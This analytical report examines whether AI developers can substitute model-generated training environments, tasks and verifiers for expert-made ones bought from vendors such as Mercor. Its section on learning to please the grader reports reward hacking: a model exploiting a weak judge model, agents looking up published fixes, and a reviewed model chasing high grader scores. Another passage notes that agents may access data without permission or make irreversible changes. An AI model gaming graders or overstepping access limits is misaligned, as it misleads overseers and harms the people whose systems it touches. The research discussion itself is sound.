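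Alibaba has disclosed the most among these companies. AutoForge reports measured gains for a 30B model, and Wang and colleagues note that Tongyi Lab had already described a pipeline for producing examples to imitate. These disclosures don't show how much generated workplaces contributed to Alibaba's flagship Qwen models.

DeepSeek's work is more closely tied to a main product. According to Wang and colleagues, its 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 introduced a pipeline for creating thousands of executable environments for general agents. A developer would be unlikely to build such a pipeline for a major model unless it expected the results to be useful. But its existence doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from it, or whether DeepSeek bought fewer environments as a result. Neither DeepSeek nor Tongyi Lab had released its pipeline or environments when Wang and colleagues wrote.

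Among American companies, Amazon has published AutoGym's methods and difficulty tests, but these don't show whether Amazon's commercial models train on the tasks. Snowflake's work matters more to a small developer, because Wang and colleagues released both the pipeline and the 1,000 environments. A developer who wants to give an agent basic practice with business tools can now download that practice without needing a vendor or a generator.

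### Are the resulting agents good enough?

The argument's third premise is that agents trained on generated material are good enough for the developer's purposes. The best test would be to train the same model once on generated environments and once on a vendor's, with the same computing budget. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with equal training budgets, using τ²-bench's human-built environment in place of a vendor's.

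The 30B model scored 37.8% after training directly in the human-built environment and 38.4% after training on Agent World Model, a difference of one task on a 164-task test. After training in TRACE's targeted environments, it scored 48.2%. These results are encouraging for generated environments, but they are weak evidence of how those environments compare with what vendors sell. τ²-bench is a small benchmark designed for testing, whereas a vendor might supply thousands of tasks chosen to suit the buyer's model. TRACE also needed the human-built environment to find out what the agent was bad at.

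In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues also tested the model without further training, adding refined descriptions of the missing skills to its instructions instead. It scored 39.6%, slightly more than after training on Agent World Model. Broad practice in simulated services may therefore add little that better instructions couldn't, at least for this model and this test.

Stronger models also gain less from generated environments. TRACE added 15 points to the 30B model's score on SWE-bench Verified but only 5.2 points to that of Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model that started at 68%. On τ²-bench, the 30B model gained 15.3 points and Qwen3.6-27B gained 9.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that already solves most tasks has less room to improve.

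For the leading developers, a bigger obstacle is that the generated tasks are too easy. Noronha and colleagues compared Agent World Model's tasks with 300 that human experts had written for the same seven office tools. They counted a task as easy if Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 0.8 on average. 66% of the experts' tasks were easy, compared with 90% of the generated tasks that remained after reviewers removed 83 of the original 300 for faulty checks or inconsistent environments. Newer models would presumably learn even less from the generated tasks.

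AutoGym shows that generated tasks can be at least as hard as the experts' tasks. But training works best on tasks the model sometimes solves, so harder tasks aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 had average scores between 0.3 and 0.8 on 12% of the experts' tasks, 35% of the tasks from AutoGym's easier settings, and 10% of those from its harder settings. By this measure, the easier settings gave more useful practice than the experts' tasks or the harder settings. Many tasks that seemed hard were also broken. Before repair, 57% of the tasks from the harder settings seemed hard, compared with 39% of those that survived.

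A secret developer with a lower standard could download Qwen3.6-27B, which already fixes most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and adapt it to a particular job with generated environments. TRACE's gains suggest that a handful of well-chosen environments can be enough. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for an organisation that wants a competent agent for a specific kind of work, and much weaker for one competing to build the best agent in the world.

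The greatest uncertainty is how closely the simulations resemble real work. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment functions correctly, but have done too little to measure its realism, variety and complexity. Agent World Model, for example, assumes that the user has already logged in and doesn't train agents to respect access limits. Wang and colleagues warn that an overeager agent could look at data without permission or make irreversible changes. A developer might not discover this behavior until it connected the agent to a real company's systems.

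Wang and colleagues also leave tasks that span several services to future work. Such tasks are common in office work. An employee might read a complaint in Gmail, look up the customer in Salesforce and ask a colleague about it on Slack. The simulated copies of these services would need consistent records of who the customer is and what has already happened, and an agent that works through the screen would need convincing versions of all three interfaces. A developer still has good reason to buy a simulated workplace for that kind of training.

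## Automatic grading and its errors

A developer that generates its own environments and tasks also needs verifiers. A faulty verifier can do more harm than a faulty web page, because when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. Most automatic verifiers run code, compare database records, count votes or have a model grade the attempt against a rubric.

### What each kind can establish

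Tests show only whether a program returns the expected output for the inputs somebody chose. In the parking example, a function could pass at 61 and 120 minutes and still overcharge for a stay that runs past midnight. Checks can also be too strict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a maths verifier that compares answers as text. It would mark 1/e² − 1/6 wrong if the stored answer were (6 − e²)/6e², an equal expression.

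Comparing the final state of a database works for anything that leaves a record. It suits long tasks because the agent can take any route to the right result. But it misses actions that change nothing, such as reading another customer's file, and it covers only the fields the verifier's author thought to compare. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the companies that sell training data, describes an email marked "sent" that may have gone to the wrong person or without its attachment. A better verifier could check the recipient and the attachment, but no database field shows whether a business trip was well planned.

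A majority vote needs no answer key, but it shows only which answer the model gives most often. This is why R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions got harder.

Graders can use a rubric for work that no program can check, such as a legal memo. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models to write, a judge model scores each item on the rubric, and a program divides the total by the maximum possible. Scores of 4 out of 5, 2 out of 5 and 6 out of 10 give a reward of 12/20, or 0.6. If the scoring call fails, the reward defaults to 0.4, so a draft that deserved 0.2 would receive twice that.

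Adding up points also hides differences between answers. A medical answer with the right diagnosis but no warning about side effects could earn the same score as one with the wrong diagnosis and the warning. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much each criterion reveals about the quality of the whole answer. Their 4B model scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, so better scoring helps a little, but it can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important.

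### When successes are rare

A verifier that wrongly accepts only 2% of failures can still produce a large share of false rewards when tasks are hard. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and solves 5% of them. The verifier accepts the 50 real successes and 19 of the 950 failures, so 19 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 28%, are false. If the model had solved half the tasks, the verifier would have accepted 500 real successes and 10 failures, and the false share would be 2%.

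In general, if p is the true solve rate, f is the share of failures that the verifier accepts, and it accepts every real success, then

false share = f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)]

| True solve rate | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 66% | 91% |
| 5% | 9% | 28% | 66% |
| 20% | 2% | 7% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

GRPO makes this worse, because a lone accepted attempt in a group of eight gets the same large advantage whether or not it solved the task. If the solve rate is 5% and f is 2%, about 44% of groups of eight contain at least one accepted attempt. In nearly a quarter of those groups, every accepted attempt is false. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the extra attempts produce false successes at the same rate.

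False acceptances also undermine the usual way of checking that a hard task is possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the verifier accepts 2% of failures at random, it will pass at least one of 64 attempts at an impossible task about 73% of the time. A measured pass rate of 2% could therefore mean that the task is very hard, or that it is impossible and the verifier occasionally accepts failures.

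To keep false successes below 10% of rewarded attempts, a developer can use a verifier that wrongly passes about 11% of failed attempts if the model solves half its tasks, but only about 0.6% if it solves one in twenty. Frontier developers need hard tasks, so they need much more accurate verifiers than developers that train on moderately difficult ones.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

How much harm would that 28% do? *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a formula for the average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect attempts under GRPO:

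gap = J / √(q(1 − q)), where J = 1 − (false rejection rate) − (false acceptance rate)

Here q is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. With a 5% solve rate and a perfect verifier, the gap is 4.59. If the verifier accepts 2% of failures, J is 0.98 and q is 0.069, so the gap falls by only 16%, to 3.87. Training still discourages the other 98% of failures. Learning stops when J reaches zero, and below zero the formula gives incorrect attempts a higher average advantage than correct ones.

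This is reassuring only if errors are randomly distributed among failures. Plesner and colleagues tested errors of roughly that kind by training an 8B Qwen model on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In some groups of attempts, they reversed every test result, so passes became failures and vice versa. Reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the average training signal, because the reversed groups cancel out some of the correct ones.

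At every error rate tested up to 20%, the model's score on 90 other problems stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached with correct results. The score fell by about two points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The margins of error were wider than the smaller differences, so real losses of several points are possible. The pattern of errors also mattered. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts gave a best score of 86.4, compared with 89.1 for reversing 10% of whole groups.

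Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time a problem came up in training, so no particular wrong answer kept earning rewards. But a real test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of these repeated errors by training a 1.5B Qwen model on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a newer set of about 105 per problem. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

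The original tests overstated the first copy's success during training by 8.4 points. Yet on unseen problems it finished only 0.2 points behind the copy trained with the newer tests, and Zhang estimated with a statistical test that the gap was likely no more than 0.75 points. Zhang also checked all 2,821 of the first copy's programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. About 48% were genuinely wrong, so the small gap can't be explained by the extra passes all being harmless technicalities.

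A likely explanation is that the model never learned to exploit the gaps. It produced the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and false passes did not become more common during training. This may not hold for larger models, longer training or agent tasks, and Zhang limits the claims to the scale tested. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false acceptances caused anything from an early plateau to a complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors.

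### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking is worse than an occasional lucky pass because training makes it more common. Plesner and colleagues seem to have produced an example when they had another model predict whether code would pass the tests instead of running them. With a 30B model as judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached when the tests were run. With a 4B judge, its score peaked early at 70.4 and fell to 65.2 by the end of training, while the reward from the judge rose.

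The researchers ran each judge only once and did not establish what the model had learned to exploit. Still, the contrast between the judges suggests that a developer can't safely use the cheapest available model as a verifier. The weak judge rarely rejected correct code, and its main fault was accepting too much wrong code. A developer watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress.

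Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment. A coding agent might, for example, search for a published solution or look through the repository's later versions for the real fix. One founder said that making a verifier robust took many rounds of checking. Preventing reward hacking was still a top priority even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

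More capable models may also be better at figuring out what a grader wants. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. Length is another concern. Zhang cites a finding that in long agent tasks the verification gap widens by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

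### Tests written by people

Human-made verifiers also have serious faults. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports that many of the coding experiments use, was supposed to be clean. Expert engineers had selected it from 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

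The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. An agent could fix the bug, call its function something else and still fail. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

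If a developer trained a model on such a task, the verifier would penalize some correct solutions. Suppose four of eight attempts fix the bug, but only one happens to use the required name. The other three correct attempts get the same negative advantage as the failures. A model might also pass because it remembers the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning in one drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

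The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a strong model often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Picking problems this way helps find tests that are too strict, but it is likely to miss tests that are too loose, because a model usually passes those. Zhang cites a separate audit of SWE-bench Verified and the training collection R2E-Gym, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Prime Intellect had kept 99% of R2E-Gym's tasks, but its checks couldn't show whether the tests would also pass a wrong fix.

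*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit in which OpenAI used agents to help look for these faults in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated them by running tests and reading past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

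The two reviews differed most on loose tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents and researcher in 4.1%. Some engineers may have been too strict, and there was no perfect answer to check them against. But if they were right, the agents missed more than half of the faults that produce false successes. In a small exploratory test, Zhang also found that two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests. If a developer uses one model to write both the solutions and the checks, the checks will probably miss some of the errors in the solutions.

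### Can models write good rubrics?

Much office and professional work can't be checked by running tests, so automatic grading depends on rubrics that a model can both write and apply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives some of the best evidence that this works. For each question in medicine or science, a strong model wrote a list of criteria based on a reference answer. Training against those criteria produced strong gains, while a fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what mattered in each question.

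The models relied on reference answers in place of expert supervision, and rubrics written with these answers matched human preferences better than rubrics written without them. GPT-4o mini also judged the final results, so some of the gains could reflect its biases.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compares model-written rubrics more directly with human work. On 200 training cases, scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores under human-revised ones by an average of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, its versions differed from one another by about as much, 0.120. The agreement is close, but people revised the reference rubrics instead of writing them independently, which may have made agreement easier. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, so the model's rubrics probably erred towards accepting too much, which is the more dangerous error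 on hard tasks.

Applying a rubric can be easier than writing one. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether agents had taken any of the actions that the rubric for each situation listed as unsafe, which is a fairly concrete question. On 300 attempts, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90.0% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. The reviewers saw the model's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

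Once people have written good criteria, grading with them costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4B model on about 320 prompts from a set of 402, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. All the judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably somewhat overstated, because *Autorubric* used those same prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions. The training score began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

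### When experts disagree

Some work requires judgement that nobody has managed to turn into criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers had reported strong confidence.

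The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Because there were so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten points, and almost none did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

When a judge compares two attempts and prefers the wrong one, it reverses the training signal. A judge that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% therefore leaves only 20% of the average signal, while one that is right 77% of the time leaves 54%. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the model's performance fell sharply at a 40% error rate.

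But the 77% also overstates how well the researchers agreed on their own. Before any discussion or filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53%, barely better than chance. One of the creators of *TASTE* accepted, in a reply to readers, that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed a question, which the models did not get to do. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

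Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how closely each one answers it. A developer might be able to correct such a specific fault.

Another approach is to grade a choice by what happens afterwards. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes points in long tasks where an agent could have gone in different directions, and labels the better direction by its recorded outcome. This needs no expert opinion, and the paper reports that training on this kind of judgement improved agents' success. It works for choices that lead to a measurable result fairly soon, such as which machine learning experiment to run. It is much less useful for a research proposal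 whose value may become clear only in several years, or for legal advice that is never tested in court.

### How much human judgement is still needed

For code and database tasks, people mainly need to audit the verifiers, and they can learn a lot from a sample. If 28% of accepted attempts are false, checking 100 of them by hand would estimate that share to within about nine percentage points. At half an hour each, the audit would take 50 hours. Reviewing 5,000 tasks at the same rate would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's audits were far more intensive, and 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks required 1,430 separate reviews, but a benchmark that other companies rely on needs a higher standard than training tasks do.

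Models can narrow down what people have to check, as OpenAI's filter did, but they are less able to replace people altogether. Zhang cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof concerns measuring a model's performance, and training may tolerate more error. But a developer still needs some trustworthy labels to discover that its verifier has failed.

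Professional tasks need more human work because people have to set the grading standard as well as audit it. Huxiu reports that experts divide some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. One Chinese company's collection has 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with about 22 criteria each, or roughly 70,000 criteria in total. Models could draft many of these criteria from reference answers, leaving experts to write the reference answers and tighten the criteria. Each label for TASTE's open-ended questions took two people up to an hour each, so 1,000 labels for similar questions could take 2,000 hours of experienced researchers' time.

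A small company training a coding agent can probably get 50 hours of work from its own engineers, but a company training a medical agent would need doctors, and it may not employ any.

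## What developers still buy from people

A company that wants a medical agent but employs no doctors can hire them through a vendor. The argument's fourth premise is that developers will buy less from vendors once models can write training material, and that secret developers will cut back the most. SWE-smith and Absolute Zero both appeared in 2025, so if generated tasks were displacing purchased ones on a large scale, vendors' sales should have started to fall in 2026.

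### Vendors' sales in 2026

Mercor's sales grew quickly. Its annualised revenue was $450 million in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, and Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives a reported figure of $1 billion for the following spring. Annualised revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, as The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* explains, so one good month can inflate it. The $614 million that Mercor took in during the first half of 2026, or about $1.23 billion a year, is a better guide.

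Most of that money went to people. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, reports that contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, or roughly $410 million over the six months. Mercor was paying them over $1.5 million a day in early spring and about $2 million a day in May. In July, a job advert, Mercor's *Research Engineer, Environments* (2026), put the figure at over $4 million a day. Companies tend to quote flattering numbers in adverts, but spending on human work was already rising between early spring and May.

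The figures for other vendors are patchier, and many describe funding instead of sales.

| Vendor | Revenue | Funding and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026 |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024; an estimated rate of about $1 billion a year in January 2026 | – |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million a year from Chinese customers | Valued at $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September |
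| Bespoke Labs | – | Raised $40 million in two rounds, announced in July 2026 |
| UniPat | – | Reportedly discussed raising $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in September 2026 |

Surge's two sales figures show no growth, but they don't establish that sales fell, because one comes from a Forbes interview that Huxiu cites and the other is an estimate by Kourabi and Patel.

AfterQuery's valuation rose more than tenfold in five months, according to the podcast Silicon Valley 101. This is weak evidence about demand for human work, because an investor might expect AfterQuery either to sell more expert labour or to replace the experts with models and keep the savings. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, and that its backers include employees of Anthropic,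 OpenAI and Meta. Some people close to the buyers evidently expect a market for simulated workplaces. The reported investors in UniPat, a Chinese company less than a year old, are Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models.

Mercor is expanding in the same direction. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company bought Deeptune in July. Kourabi and Patel had listed Deeptune among the startups that build replicas of workplace software. The Information expects the planned Asian office to open next year.

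A vendor could also grow by taking business from another. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but several leading developers mostly stopped using it after Meta bought a large stake, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they requested. Scale and Surge had combined revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024. In early 2026, Mercor and Surge together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $2.2 billion a year. That figure excludes whatever revenue Scale had kept, as well as the other large vendors and more than 35 environment startups. Total spending has probably grown, but more slowly than Mercor's revenue.

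Purchases can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after hackers claimed to have stolen four terabytes of the company's data in March 2026. OpenAI is building its own team to recruit and manage experts, which would save it the vendors' profit margin, and xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Drive, so it has little reason to buy copies of them. A monitor who saw OpenAI's payments to vendors shrink could easily attribute the drop to generated tasks when OpenAI had hired the experts itself.

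### Buyers that test what they bought

High spending doesn't prove that purchased material is useful, since a rich company can waste money. Some Chinese developers now check by training one copy of a model with a vendor's data and another without it, then comparing the two (an ablation). Huxiu reports that buyers test vendors one at a time and permanently drop those whose data brings no improvement.

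If a vendor keeps its contract after such a test, its data probably added something the developer's own material lacked. That is better evidence against the fourth premise than revenue alone. It would be stronger if buyers published their results or compared each vendor's tasks with the same number of generated ones.

The tests are often rough, though. Buyers may only read a sample or train a very small model, and one company can find a dataset useful while another finds it worthless. Companies also buy data for reasons other than its quality. A purchasing manager told Huxiu that big companies had approved large budgets for both chips and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips were hard to get, but the data money was already approved, and buying more data seemed unlikely to make the model worse. Orders also depend heavily on whom a vendor knows, and some vendors have reportedly offered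 shares to people who influence purchasing. Some of this spending would presumably continue for a while even if generated tasks were just as good.

### Fewer hours, more tasks

The sales figures could mean that automation is replacing human work but the rush to train agents is hiding the effect for now. They could also mean that automation is making the remaining human work more valuable, so developers spend more on experts even as each task takes less of an expert's time.

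A made-up example shows how both could happen. Spending on experts is the number of tasks times the hours per task times the hourly pay. Suppose an expert takes ten hours to build a task, and a model then takes over the routine parts and cuts this to four.

| Situation | Tasks | Hours per task | Hourly pay | Total hours | Spending on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 10 | $80 | 10,000 | $800,000 |
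| Same number of tasks | 1,000 | 4 | $80 | 4,000 | $320,000 |
| Three times as many tasks | 3,000 | 4 | $80 | 12,000 | $960,000 |
| Three times as many tasks, scarcer experts | 3,000 | 4 | $120 | 12,000 | $1,440,000 |

The developer spends less than before if it wants only the original 1,000 tasks, but more if cheaper tasks lead it to order more than 2,500. The last row adds higher pay, which is plausible if models do the easy work and only a few people can do the rest.

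Some parts of a real task are easier for a model to produce than others. For one type of task in APEX-SWE, a benchmark that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also prepares chat records, a monitoring system and a reference repair. A model could write the ordinary logs in seconds. Choosing a fault that would puzzle a good engineer for the right reasons is harder, although AutoGym's results suggest that models can do some of that too.

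According to Huxiu, a developer might also buy 100,000 items and rewrite them into 300,000. This cuts the human time behind each training example by two-thirds, but the vendor gets paid the same. The developer won't buy the same material twice, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law has to find lawyers from another.

Mercor's forecasts fit the second reading. It told investors that its revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030 and that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the work, would rise from 33% to 56%. Direct costs would then fall from 67% of revenue to 44%, but they would total about $30 billion, far more than Mercor's entire revenue today. If those costs still consisted mostly of payments to experts, Mercor would spend less on human work per dollar of revenue but much more overall. However, the forecast was a pitch to investors,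 and it assumes that revenue will grow more than fiftyfold in about four years.

The work developers buy from people has already changed. He Yunzhong, who works on post-training at Scale AI, told Silicon Valley 101 that developers had quickly collected most of the expert rubrics that were easy to get. He said demand has since dipped for rubrics that grade plain text and risen for whole environments. Sun Yiyou, a Berkeley researcher who appeared on the same programme, thought developers had barely begun to capture experts' subjective judgement. Both accounts suggest that people's work is moving to whatever models can't yet do well.

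Payments to contractors have risen since models learned to write tasks, which fits the second reading better. But nobody publishes the hours per task, and nobody knows how much developers would have spent without automation. The evidence so far suggests that purchases have not generally fallen, but they could fall later, particularly if demand for new tasks stops growing while models keep improving at the expert's part of the job.

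### Buying AI output

A payment to a vendor may cover the use of models rather than human work. Dagher reports that Mercor spends more on tokens than on "employee head count", and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* puts the company's spending on running models at three times its spending on salaries.

These comparisons cover Mercor's staff but not its contractors, who cost far more. About $67 of every $100 that customers pay goes to contractors, which leaves $33. If Mercor spent all of that on models and salaries in a ratio of three to one, about $25 would go to models. Mercor has other expenses, so the real figure must be lower unless investors are covering some of the costs. Mercor also uses some of the tokens to interview candidates and check work, rather than to produce anything customers receive.

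But at $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize's employees assumed, $25 buys almost 1.7 million tokens of text. Mercor has advertised work for lawyers qualified in China at $70 to $80 an hour, so $67 buys less than an hour from one of these lawyers. A simulated law firm could therefore contain hundreds of pages written by a model and a few paragraphs written by a lawyer, even though most of the money went to the lawyer.

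Small vendors may use hardly any human work. Huxiu cites the researcher Jinyan Su, who says most data startups, apart from a few leading companies, sell almost only synthetic data, which someone might glance at before delivery. Some make recordings of browser and computer use by running models through free personal accounts, which costs them almost nothing. Others have run leading models in bulk, collected their written reasoning and sold it as training data. Customers sometimes think they are buying human work. Buyers of annotated data often inspect only 3–5% of an order, and Huxiu describes subcontractors who prepare that part carefully and use a script to fill in the rest.

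People in the industry expect large developers to stop buying this sort of material because they can generate it themselves. The fourth premise is most convincing here. But as long as a vendor runs the model, the developer still makes a payment that a monitor could notice. A purchase also doesn't prove that the developer needed people to produce the material, since it may only have lacked the time or staff to run its own pipeline.

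### What 1,928 tasks achieved

The best public example of what expert-made tasks can do comes from Mercor, which sells them. Its paper *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training two open models on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, plus email and chat. Many tasks share the same company. Mercor tested the models on 480 tasks from APEX-Agents, its public benchmark. These tasks shared no companies or instructions with the training tasks.

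The larger model's single-try score rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 test tasks solved to about 131. Repeated runs of the benchmark differed by only one to three points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Training used RL alone, without a first stage of imitating worked examples.

The result shows that a fairly small set of expert tasks can substantially improve a strong open model, but not that experts had to write them, because Mercor did not train another copy on the same number of generated tasks, the most important comparison here. The company concludes that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because the best algorithm setting added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But that larger gain also reflects the computing and the RL method, so these numbers don't isolate the experts' contribution.

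Mercor also wrote both sets of tasks in the same format, and the model may have learned some habits that Mercor's graders reward. But most of the improvement remained when Mercor gave the models a different set of tools, and both models also improved on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work that Mercor did not design. The smaller model's skills transferred better, perhaps because it had learned to rely on writing code. Vendors have reason to publish their successes and leave out datasets that didn't help, so these results are better evidence that expert tasks can improve a model than that they usually do.

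Before training the smaller model, Mercor read through its attempts and found that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it worked and that the PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing these and similar faults, and adding some reminders, raised the untrained model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimates that one full pass through the training tasks would have raised the unrepaired system's score by about as much. Expert-made environments can evidently have basic bugs too, and a developer that scored the old model before the repairs and the new one afterwards would overestimate how much the purchased tasks helped.

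A useful purchase can be even smaller. In January, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that fewer than 1,000 expert-made examples nearly doubled another open model's score on the same benchmark. At vendors' usual prices, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026. The 1,928 tasks were a ready-made product, so a customer could have bought them without describing its project in a custom order. Mercor used the same tasks for both models.

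More ambitious buyers need more examples. A Chinese training team told Huxiu that it takes 10,000 to 100,000 good ones to bring a model to a high standard in one field. In Mercor's best result, the larger model still failed almost three-quarters of the test tasks, so a couple of thousand examples may greatly improve an agent without making it reliable.

### China as a partial comparison

China seems to be a test of how far developers can get without vendors. Dagher notes that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. Those laboratories had still built some of the world's best open models.

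However, the developers of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 did make purchases. Surge's environments may have played a major part in improving both models, though Kourabi and Patel give no experiment to support this, and a vendor told Huxiu that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, rarely buys from outside. These claims could both be true if a few well-chosen environments made a large difference, or if Moonshot bought more in 2025 than it does now. Without knowing what Surge delivered, we can't tell how good the models would have been without it.

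Chinese developers could also train their models on the output of stronger ones. According to Huxiu, many did this for two years and quickly reached 80–90% of the leading models' performance. They began buying expert data heavily in 2026, after American companies restricted access to their models and imitation alone stopped closing the gap. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all increased their outside purchases that year. The percentages are rough, but the timing suggests that these companies didn't need much expert data until they tried to match the leading models.

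Chinese laboratories may also have held back from buying environments earlier because they were doing little RL and so needed few environments, whether bought or made in-house. In January, Kourabi and Patel thought that most of these laboratories were still early in scaling up RL, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining.

A developer without vendors can still rely on human work. Huxiu's sources say that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and that researchers at some laboratories label examples while they wait for chips. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub as well as the environments it generated. It now also has staff dedicated to buying data. Automation seems to have changed the work of DeepSeek's staff more than it has removed the need for them.

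The Chinese market has also changed since Lambert's visit. Alibaba and ByteDance now run platforms that pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $71) per task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June the Chinese government called for industry experts to take a larger part in preparing training data. Chinese developers with good generation pipelines are therefore building the kind of expert workforce American vendors already have, which suggests that generated tasks don't meet all their needs.

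### What a secret project would need

All these buyers want to quickly build models that compete with the world's best across many kinds of work. A secret project may want only a weaker agent for one job, and it can start from an open model.

Mercor describes this kind of customer in its own sales pitch. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a business can further train a capable open model with a fraction of the resources a frontier developer needs. Mercor expects such businesses to become its main market, with the 2,000 largest companies providing 57% of its revenue by 2030. If that happens, vendors will no longer have just a handful of well-known customers, and an order for 2,000 tasks from an unfamiliar company will look routine.

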